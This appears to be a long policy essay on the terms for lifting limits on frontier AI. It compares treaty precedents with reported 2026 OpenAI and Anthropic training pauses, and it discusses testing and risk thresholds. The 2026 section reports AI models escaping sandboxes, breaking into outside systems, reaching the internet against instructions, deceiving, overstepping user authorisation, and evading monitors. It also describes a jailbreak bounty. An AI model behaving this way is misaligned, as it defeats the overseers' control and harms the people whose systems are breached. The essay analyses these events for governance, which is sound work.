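The 2015 Iran nuclear deal is the closest precedent for an exit that depends on evidence. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for staged relief from sanctions. One stage, Transition Day, would come eight years after the deal's adoption, or earlier if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use. On that day, the European Union would end its remaining nuclear sanctions and the United States would seek to repeal some of its own.

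The 2015 Iran nuclear deal set a date, called Transition Day, for lifting some restrictions. The date would come sooner if the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use, but it could not be delayed if the evidence was bad. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits the next year. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, against the deal's limit of 3.67%. The IAEA never reached its conclusion, but Transition Day still arrived on 18 October 2023, and UN restrictions on Iran's missile trade lapsed. European governments kept their own sanctions, saying that Iran had broken the deal.

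If the deal had specified whichever came *later*, the restrictions would have continued until the inspectors were satisfied, possibly forever. That one word determines which side prevails in a deadlock, as the default rules do in Finke's comparison. If an AI agreement relaxed after five years or after a successful safety review, whichever came first, developers would have a reason to want the review completed only if they expected to pass it within the five years.

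The deal also let any participant bring back the earlier UN sanctions. Britain, France and Germany started the thirty-day process in late August 2025, partly because this right was due to expire on 18 October, and the sanctions returned in September. An expiry date on a safeguard may encourage governments to use it while they can, even if more negotiation would be better.

Participants in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal disagreed about who could use its snapback mechanism, which restores UN sanctions. The United States tried in August 2020, but nearly all the other members of the Security Council rejected the attempt because the United States had already left the deal. Russia and China also rejected the attempt by France, Germany and the United Kingdom in 2025, and have refused to recognise the restored sanctions. An AI treaty with a similar mechanism should specify whether a state can still use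 it after leaving the treaty or breaking its own commitments.

### Letting scientific reviews move the limit

The Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties have changed the limits repeatedly without ending or renegotiating the treaty. Expert panels assess the science, the environmental effects and the available substitutes at least every four years, and the parties may then adjust the schedule for chemicals already covered. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes majorities of both the developing countries and the others. The change then binds all parties, even those who voted against it, without new ratifications. Adding a new chemical is harder because it takes an amendment that each country has to ratify.

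The Montreal Protocol's original 1987 schedule would have halved the use of CFCs, the main chemicals it covered, by about the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed to end their use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996 for developed countries. The parties have used the protocol's adjustment procedure mostly to tighten limits, and have usually loosened them through exemptions. For example, countries could apply to keep using CFCs in asthma inhalers, and an expert panel reviewed the requests until manufacturers had switched to substitutes.

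The exemptions resemble the exceptions for medicine and safety work in the MIRI draft, and they suggest that parties can grant limited exceptions for years without losing control of the general limit. The voting rule is probably harder to copy. By 1990 substitutes were on the way, and governments were mainly arguing about how fast to switch. Frontier AI has no available substitute, and the United States and China would have to let other countries raise or lower their AI cap against their wishes.

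### Moratoria that scientists ended

In July 1974 a group of American biologists wrote a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried that the experiments could give bacteria new toxins, resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour-causing viruses. They wanted the postponement to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the modified organisms from spreading. The letter also called for an international meeting early the following year and an advisory committee at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

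About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They still did not know how dangerous recombinant DNA experiments were, so they relied on containment, the second of the two conditions the 1974 letter had set for ending the moratorium. They agreed that most work could proceed in laboratories with safety measures matched to the estimated risk, often using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside, and that researchers would continue to postpone the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines based on this approach for the research it funded.

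The NIH then relaxed its guidelines on recombinant DNA research in response to evidence about the risks. At a workshop in 1977, specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. Researchers also put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found them much less infectious than the virus itself. They had to do this work in a maximum-containment laboratory. The NIH loosened the guidelines in 1978 and again over the next few years, until most experiments were exempt.

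The moratorium on recombinant DNA research is the most encouraging precedent for ending a limit gradually, but several conditions helped. It was voluntary and short, and scientists could test the danger directly on a small scale. The weakened bacteria they tested also could not behave well during a test in order to cause harm later, a possibility that AI testers have to consider.

The scientists were also judging the risks of their own research, which some outsiders did not accept. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months while a panel of residents without expertise in the field studied the question. The panel recommended allowing the work with a few extra precautions, and the city agreed. A review by people with no stake in the research can therefore support relaxation,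 and the panel's independence probably made its recommendation easier for the city to accept.

The record on gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more transmissible or dangerous, is less reassuring. Influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in January 2012, after two teams had made bird flu spread between ferrets, and kept it for about a year. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding such experiments on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It planned to resume funding once an expert review had led to a new policy.

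The US government lifted its pause on funding for some gain-of-function research in December 2017, after a long assessment of risks and benefits, once it had a new system for checking proposed projects. The condition for lifting the pause was therefore to complete a procedure, and experts still disagreed about how dangerous the experiments were. The new system examined only a handful of projects. In May 2025 Trump signed an order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the government had another new policy.

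Parties to an AI agreement could make the same mistake by raising the cap just because a safety institute or licensing system had been created. It would be better to check what the new institution had refused or caught. The American pause also covered only federal funding, so private and foreign laboratories could continue.

### Moratoria that outlasted their conditions

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, which manages whaling under a 1946 treaty, voted to set commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. The commission was to keep the ban under review based on "the best scientific advice," and by 1990 at the latest to assess its effects and consider other limits.

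The scientists were late, but they gave the commission the procedure it needed, which calculates a safe catch from the estimated number of whales and the record of past catches. It allows less hunting when the estimates are uncertain, and none if a population is below 54% of its original size. They tested it in computer simulations that covered a hundred years and included cases in which the data were wrong. The chair of the scientific committee resigned in protest in 1993 because the commission had not adopted the committee's unanimous advice. The commission accepted the procedure in 1994 but declined to apply it until members had also agreed on inspection and observers. Those talks had failed by 2007, and the ban remains.

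The whaling moratorium is the most relevant of these cases to AI, because scientists had a numerical rule for calculating catch limits from evidence, yet it had almost no effect on the ban. Many members had come to oppose killing whales for profit at all, so showing that a population was healthy no longer addressed their objection. The ban continues unless three-quarters of the votes favor raising the catch limits. Parties to an AI agreement who worry mainly about unemployment or concentrated power could just as reasonably reject a safety case that addresses only the risk of losing control of AI.

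Some countries that wanted to hunt whales did not wait for the ban to be lifted. Norway, which had formally objected to the ban, resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the International Whaling Commission in 1992 and, as Helfer describes, set up a separate organisation with other whaling countries before rejoining in 2002. Japan left in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The ban still binds the other members, most of which had no wish to hunt whales. If an AI cap stopped reflecting the evidence in this way, the countries most likely to leave would be those with large AI industries, and the cap would achieve little without them.

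The Antarctic Treaty parties had already negotiated rules for mining when Australia and France refused to accept them in 1989. In 1991 the parties replaced those rules with a protocol that prohibits all activity relating to minerals except scientific research. The ban has no expiry date, although people often report that it ends in 2048. That is the first year in which a party can call a conference to review the protocol. Before then, any change needs the agreement of all the parties with voting rights.

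After 2048, the Madrid Protocol's ban on mining in Antarctica can end only if binding rules on mining are in force, including an agreed way to decide whether any mining is acceptable. Three-quarters of the voting parties would have to ratify the change, including all 26 that had voting rights when the protocol was adopted. If a change has been adopted but has not taken effect within three years, any party may give notice and leave two years later.

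Requiring a replacement before a cap can end would suit an AI agreement well, because the cap could not expire and leave nothing behind. It would also force the parties to write rules for supervised development before anyone could profit from them. The exit right usefully balances this requirement by letting a country leave lawfully after waiting through the procedure. But the Antarctic rule has never been seriously tested, because mining there would be extremely expensive and no government has lost much by waiting. The procedure would also take more than five years from the conference to the end of the notice period.

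### What larger samples of treaties show

Larger collections of treaties give a better idea of what is normal. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) uses a random sample of 142 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series. Helfer reports that 60% had a withdrawal clause. Nearly all the human rights agreements had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not. The agreements with a clause are presumably the 86 whose notice periods Finke uses for comparison.

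Koremenos and Nau found that longer notice periods tend to accompany agreements whose members have a strong incentive to cheat, according to *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020). Members of an AI limit would have such an incentive, since a country that secretly continued development could gain a large advantage. Finke's four-month notice period is already short compared with the sample as a whole, so it is even shorter by the standards of this kind of agreement. However, the sample consists mostly of bilateral treaties on ordinary subjects, and the fact that negotiators chose longer notice periods does not prove that those periods worked.

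Long notice periods for withdrawal do not seem to deter countries from joining treaties. Peacock and colleagues studied 619 environmental treaties, focusing on the years 2004 to 2014, and found that states were more likely to sign the few with relatively long notice periods. States were also more likely to sign a treaty if they had already signed others with the same type of withdrawal clause. Peacock and colleagues suggest that officials prefer familiar wording, partly because it confirms their past advice. This preference may be an obstacle to exit conditions based on AI safety evidence, which no foreign ministry has signed before. Negotiators could make such conditions easier to accept by placing them inside a familiar structure, such as a review conference.

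Few treaties are completely rigid. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos 2016) found that 70% of the agreements in its sample had withdrawal clauses and 19% had escape clauses, which let members suspend particular obligations for a time. Only 13 agreements, about 6%, had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or time limit. An AI treaty with no exit at all would therefore be unusual.

Leaving a withdrawal clause out of an AI treaty would not settle whether governments could leave it. During the drafting of the Vienna Convention, Humphrey Waldock proposed that disarmament treaties without such a clause should continue indefinitely. According to Helfer, the drafters were divided and settled on the vaguer test in Article 56. Governments could argue for years over how that test applied to an AI treaty.

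Most withdrawal clauses go unused. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, affecting only 191 of the agreements, or 3.5%. Some withdrawals were bargaining moves. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, to press them to change, and later rejoined. These figures suggest that treaties lose members less often than the famous failures imply. But most agreements require governments to give up far less than a cap on frontier AI would, so the low rate of withdrawal is weak evidence about how long such a cap would hold.

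### Whether pauses become permanent

In a September 2023 online debate on pausing AI, Matthew Barnett argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that moratoria on technologies tend to end quickly or become indefinite bans. His examples of short ones include the pauses on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research. Among the lasting ones, he lists the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which led to the partial test ban treaty of 1963, and the bans on human cloning and on inherited genetic changes in people. He also includes Germany's three-month suspension of nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident, which became part of a permanent phase-out.

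Barnett put the chance of an indefinite AI pause at between 10% and 50%. By this he meant legal restrictions with no predictable end date that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. He expects a pause to be extended by default, because nobody knows how to prove that a system is not hiding its intentions. If companies had to prove this, he doubts they could do it within decades. Hardware accumulating during the pause would also make governments nervous about ending it.

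Barnett's examples don't fit his argument neatly. The 1958 moratorium collapsed in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States soon followed. The 1963 treaty came after another large round of explosions and still allowed underground tests. Germany had already decided to phase out nuclear power before the Fukushima accident, and the suspension reversed a recent decision to keep the plants running longer. The Washington Naval Treaty halted most battleship construction for about fifteen years and then failed, which fits neither of Barnett's groups.

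Who loses from a limit may explain the pattern better. Few people lose much from the bans on cloning, Antarctic mining or whaling, so nobody pushes hard enough to end them. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA research wanted to get back to work, and they had a large say in the rules. Powerful companies and governments would lose a great deal from limits on frontier AI, so by this reasoning those limits are more likely to break down or end early than the lasting bans were. But ten cases are too few to test the idea properly.

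Barnett argues that as computing gets cheaper, a pause on AI development would either collapse or need severe enforcement. The price of computation has historically halved about every two to three years. Even if a ban made hardware ten times more expensive, falling prices could cancel the increase in about a decade, and better training methods would cut the cost of training further. He concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state.

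Several people in the debate disagreed that a pause would lead to tyranny. One replied that governments and voters would almost certainly give up the pause before they accepted a police state, so the argument shows that a pause would end and gives little reason to fear tyranny. Scott Alexander took a similar view in *Pause For Thought*, his summary of the debate on Astral Codex Ten. He thinks global treaties usually fail because nobody signs them or they do not work, and that public support for a ban would disappear once it interfered with people's laptops. But he added that people a century ago would not have believed California could almost stop building houses without a police state.

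Another participant objected to treating a pause as all or nothing. If experts concluded that particular kinds of AI were safe in particular situations, governments could allow those while keeping the general limit. The Montreal Protocol's exemptions for inhalers worked this way. A reader also questioned Barnett's pessimism about proving AI safe, arguing that a pause of decades would be worthwhile even if it gave only a 20% chance of being 80% sure that AI was safe.

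David Manheim, who favours strong regulation, was mostly persuaded that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but not that a policy would stay in place indefinitely after everyone agreed it was irrelevant. The whaling ban is consistent with his view, since its supporters have never agreed that it is irrelevant. Manheim also left the debate hopeful because he thought most of the disagreement was about predictions and could shrink as evidence came in. Whaling shows how that hope could fail, because members of the whaling commission also disagreed about values, which better population estimates could not resolve.

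Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, expected that as countries outside the agreement caught up, they would set a deadline for lifting the limits, and the members would find it hard to relax them gradually. She also expected the members to quarrel over the timing, perhaps violently, and the public argument to stop reflecting the state of safety research.

Belrose's scenario is more plausible for AI than for any of the earlier cases because AI advances faster. The gain-of-function pause lasted a little over three years, and the whaling commission gave itself eight years to complete its review. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a fixed compute cap would become about 30 times less strict over the length of the gain-of-function pause, and more than 6,500 times less strict over eight years.

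## What AI companies did when they paused and resumed in 2026

None of those earlier limits applied to AI. The only direct evidence of frontier developers stopping work and starting again comes from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their own programmes, usually after a model did something its developers had not allowed. In every case, the company that paused also decided when to resume.

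| What paused | Trigger | What the company wanted before resuming | Length | What stayed on hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: staff access to a long-running model | The model got round its restrictions | Better monitoring, tried out on replays of earlier failures | Unclear | All but limited access |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its next models | A break-in at another company in July | Hardened research systems and wider monitoring | Two weeks | The largest planned run and much of the work on Astra |
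| Anthropic: outside hacking tests and higher-risk training tasks | Claude models entered real systems during tests | Real-time blocking of escapes, stronger isolation, rules for outside testers | Several weeks for the training tasks | Tasks awaiting review or a better monitor |
| OpenAI: training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | A model reached the internet on 20 September | Simulated attacks on its own defences, then repairs | 11 days | Internet access from training systems |
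| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and overstepping in internal tests | A model that met the company's bar | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November | GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | None (a precaution) | Satisfactory progress on security and alignment | At least six weeks | Pretraining, until January or later |

### OpenAI's pauses before September

Before the summer, OpenAI gave some of its staff a model that could work alone for very long periods. In one task, the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. It then posted its results on a public website, although staff had told it to use only an internal chat tool. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company withdrew access and built a monitor that reviews whole sessions instead of single actions.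 Staff then replayed a small set of earlier failures with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. An outside judge might have rated one of the misses as more severe: a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, which did nothing only because it timed out.

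In July, OpenAI models taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also broke into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

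OpenAI restarted work gradually. It explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had checked each type of work separately and was moving safety and alignment research to the hardened systems first. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while smaller runs produced more evidence of alignment. Training with tools on its stronger models now requires constant monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. If the monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the report is a false alarm.

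On 7 August, OpenAI also slowed its Astra model because it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level but still released it, limiting its strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). OpenAI went ahead because it believed it could control the ability. A treaty that barred models with this ability would have blocked the release, while one that required adequate controls might have allowed it.

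### Anthropic after the July incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had entered real computer systems during hacking tests. The models could reach those systems because an outside partner had mistakenly left a test environment open to the internet. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate case from a test in which it had deliberately given the model internet access.

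Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company then stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and for several weeks stopped training in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. Before restarting, it built a classifier that detects escape attempts in real time and, during tests, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It also required outside testers to commit to new practices, such as blocking internet access by default and checking the sandbox before every test. By 31 August most training had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or an updated classifier.

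Anthropic restarted this work before it had finished investigating why the models had misbehaved. Its early explanation was that they had kept believing the test was a simulation and had been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. It was also still planning an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic later gave METR eight weeks and wide access to transcripts and staff. The company therefore resumed because it could contain the models better, which is the kind of evidence that critics of the MIRI halt would accept and its supporters tend to distrust.

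Anthropic had tried a more formal restart in the spring. Its staff were producing training environments faster than they could vet them, and some training runs had accidentally rewarded models based on their written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. In April the company froze all changes to the environments for about a month and required every repaired environment to pass a new certification before reuse. Staff found faults in more than 10% of the environments. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use. Anthropic suspects that the clean-up prevented worse incidents and that the remaining flaws contributed to those in July.

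Outsiders could not easily see any of this. In mid-August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It did not disclose its training pause until 31 August. The pause covered only part of the work, so the two statements are compatible, but a rival deciding in mid-August whether to slow down would have had misleading information.

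### Eleven days in September

The hardened systems that let OpenAI restart in August failed to contain a model about a month later. On 20 September a research model in training, which was supposed to be offline, used a gap in the settings of the network's address system to reach a public chatbot. The new monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours more to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The August rule allowed 30 minutes.

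OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to escape, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. The company fixed these flaws and resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI said the tests had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. This is a modest standard, because it allows for routes that are hard to use or that monitors would notice. By November the company had also built a control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

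The public learned about the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had published a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

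Three days before the restart, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It said it was still working towards full safety cases. If an agreement had required one in 2026, OpenAI would therefore not yet have known how to write it to the standard of aviation or nuclear power.

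### The model OpenAI held back

GPT-6.1 Astra is a different case because OpenAI withheld a finished model but continued the work behind it. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar." The model had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company planned to look for the cause while continuing to refine the underlying model.

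GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Jain had described the standard without giving a number, so it is hard to tell from those remarks whether the new model was safer or had learned to pass the tests the old one failed. Alaga and Schuett had this problem in mind when they suggested harder and more varied tests for ending a pause than for starting one.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

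These pauses were all unilateral, but Anthropic had already given up its general promise to pause alone. Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching safeguards to capabilities, it promised to stop if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, from February 2026, makes a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models.

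This is a reasonable argument, but if every company will pause only while its rivals do, the least patient one decides when all of them resume, even if nobody has made progress on safety. Amodei still made one broader promise in November, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition is much harder to meet than a shortfall in safeguards.

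In June the Anthropic Institute, a research group within the company, argued in *When AI Builds Itself* that a pause would need agreed rules for both triggering and lifting it. In July a much less specific open letter, "Pacing the Frontier," asked the US government in a single sentence to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

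Companies that agreed among themselves to pause might break antitrust law, a question the legal publication Lawfare has raised. American law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade unreasonably, and a pact to hold back products would at least invite an investigation. An agreement on when to resume might look even worse than an agreement to stop, because it would set the date on which competing products could return to the market. A statute, or a treaty written into national law, would avoid most of this problem, since each company would be obeying its government instead of coordinating with its rivals.

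### Whether the companies were serving themselves

Some critics see the calls for pacing as self-interested. They worry that tighter rules would restrict competition and give established companies more influence over industry standards, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. The timing gives these critics some support, because both companies were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of about a trillion dollars when they announced their summer pauses, and a reputation for caution may appeal to investors. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the day in November it announced the pretraining delay, although one day's trading is weak evidence.

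But OpenAI also reported that pausing was very expensive and delayed its research, and it later cited the competitive harm from its September halt as a reason for common standards. The self-interest objection is more serious when applied to the terms for lifting a limit. A developer with billions of dollars can absorb a 20% monitoring overhead and employ hundreds of people to document its safeguards, but a smaller one may not be able to. If the leading companies helped write those terms, they could end up with ones that only they could meet.

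Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were "a good first step" but that the industry needed stronger preventative controls and predictable, verifiable pacing across all the leading developers.

Anthropic's latest pause is somewhat more predictable because the company announced in advance when it would review the pause and what would extend it. It moved pretraining, the first large stage of building its next model, from November to January, and said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by then (The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026)). The company alone will decide whether it is satisfied. Anthropic has reported moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work and fixing over 18,000 security issues, but those figures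 measure effort and are weak evidence of how much risk remains.

### What anyone has said about lifting a joint pause

Since September, the companies have said much more about slowing down than about speeding up again. That month OpenAI promised to advocate international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop." In October, it promised concrete proposals on pacing "soon" in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. In a November essay, Pachocki called on developers to agree on the monitoring improvements they would need before crossing each capability threshold, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

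OpenAI's proposal at the end of November comes closest to a relaxation rule. It would require safeguards at each threshold and limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, adjusting that limit as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people become more capable. The proposal does not settle who would enforce the limits or what role governments would have. Pachocki has acknowledged that scores on the proposal's preferred measure, perplexity, are difficult to compare between companies and miss the gains models make by reasoning step by step, and outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published scores because they come from its internal code (InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026)).

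Amodei's plan would let authorities block the training or release of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The block would presumably end once the safeguards were adequate. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version of the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants in law. A fixed wait at least ends without anyone having to agree, but unless someone had the power to extend it, it would end even if something alarming was found in the meantime.

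### What a treaty could borrow

The most useful precedent is probably the order in which OpenAI restarted its work. It resumed safety research first, then used smaller training runs to gather evidence, and left the largest run until last. The parties to an agreement could relax a cap in the same order. Each step would then provide better evidence about the next one than tests on models far below the cap can.

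The speed of OpenAI's repairs would be much harder to copy under an international agreement. OpenAI found and repaired the flaws in its systems within 11 days partly because it did not have to convince anyone else. If China had needed to confirm each repair, OpenAI would have had to show a rival government how to break into its research systems. Some of the flaws were in software that other companies also use, so even a description of them would have been valuable to an attacker.

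The companies also had strong reasons to restart quickly. Their staff and chips were still in place, other work continued, and each week of delay helped their competitors. Governments that had halted development for years would face different pressures, and some might prefer never to resume. The 2026 pauses are therefore evidence mainly about lifting limits too early. They lasted weeks, so they could not show whether the people in charge of a long halt would let it continue after it was no longer needed.

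## What tests could show that more capable AI is safe

In 2026 each company decided for itself whether its models were safe enough to resume work. The parties to an agreement would need a measurable standard that someone other than the developer could apply. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three candidates. Training compute is easy to count but a poor guide to danger, so the paper recommends using it only to pick out models that need closer inspection. A capability threshold, such as whether a model can help a novice obtain a biological weapon, is a better guide, and testers can check it. A risk threshold, which limits the probability of harm directly, comes closest to what governments care about, but nobody can yet measure AI risk well enough to rely on one.

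By this reasoning, a compute cap is a sensible way to begin an agreement, but the parties need other evidence to decide when to raise it.

### A tolerable level of risk

Regulators in other industries set numerical thresholds for risk. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a plant's annual risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, operators typically have to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

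The nuclear figures do not apply directly to AI, because a plant mainly endangers the people near it and a superintelligent system could endanger everyone. If an AI exposed all 8.2 billion people to a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of dying in the same catastrophe, the expected deaths would be 820,000 a year, or 8,200 at one in a million. Many regulators therefore demand lower probabilities for larger disasters. Scher and colleagues point out that governments already take strict measures against dangers hundreds of times less likely than a 10% chance of extinction. But under the stopping rules of Binder and Bostrom, which also count what people lose by waiting, launch was acceptable at risks from 0.5% to 11% in the worked example. Governments would have to settle that disagreement before they could set a numerical limit.

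Governments that set a limit on acceptable risk would then have to find out whether a system met it. Engineers estimate the risk of a reactor by combining the known failure rates of its parts along each path to an accident. Nobody has a complete list of the paths from a general-purpose AI to a catastrophe, and there are no past AI catastrophes to count. Small errors in the estimates also multiply. Suppose an attack with an AI's help requires four things to go right for the attacker, and experts can estimate each probability only to within a factor of three. In the worst case, their combined estimate is wrong by a factor of 81. If they estimated 1 in 100,000, the true probability could be anywhere from about 1 in 1,200 to 1 in 8 million.

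With errors this large, a company that had to show a low risk could do so by choosing optimistic assumptions, without lying. Koessler and colleagues still see value in setting the limit early, so that companies can't decide afterwards that whatever risk they found was acceptable. They suggest choosing a tolerable risk, mapping the ways AI could cause harm, and working out which AI abilities would push the risk over the limit. Those abilities become the thresholds that developers test for.

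### How many clean tests are enough

Testing a system many times seems to avoid guesswork. If it fails each independent trial with probability p, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability

(1 − p)^n.

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is about e^(−np). Testers who see no failures can reject, with 95% confidence, any p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. Setting the chance equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials, testers therefore need about 30,000 trials without a failure. The table assumes that each trial takes an hour and that testers run 1,000 copies of the system at once.

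| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 hour |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 125 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340 years |

Thirty hours of testing is very little, so testers could feasibly check a limit of 1 in 10,000 per task. A limit of 1 in 10,000 per year is much harder to check. If a system performed a billion tasks a year and any one failure could be catastrophic, the limit would allow one failure in ten trillion tasks, and testers would need 30 trillion trials without a failure. Bostrom's model of pass-or-fail tests had the same weakness at much higher levels of risk.

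A single failure need not end the test, since about 47,000 trials with one failure support the same conclusion as 30,000 with none. But if developers repair the fault, they have a different system and should start counting again. Developers could also exploit chance by submitting many slightly different systems. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure, so a developer who submitted twenty of them would have a 64% chance that at least one passed. An agreement would have to make developers register every attempt in advance and report every result.

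The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Thirty thousand small variations on one scenario provide much less information than thirty thousand different scenarios. If 1 in 1,000 real tasks is of a type the testers never thought of, and the system always fails at that type, it could pass every test and then fail ten times as often as the limit allows.

### Trials with paid attackers

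Of all the risks, testers can study misuse most realistically, because they can hire people to attempt it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a defence that Anthropic built around its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Additional AI models, called classifiers, read each question and answer and blocked dangerous material. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics.

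Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the system over two months, and 183 took part. They received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past the safeguards that would draw out detailed answers to all ten. After more than 3,000 hours of work, nobody had obtained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. When Sharma and colleagues required detail similar to the unguarded model's, nobody obtained answers to more than six.

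One entry looked like a success at first, but it relied on a software error that let up to 128 more tokens (fragments of words) through after a classifier had flagged the answer. Testers therefore need to attack the complete system that people will use, including the ordinary software that connects its parts.

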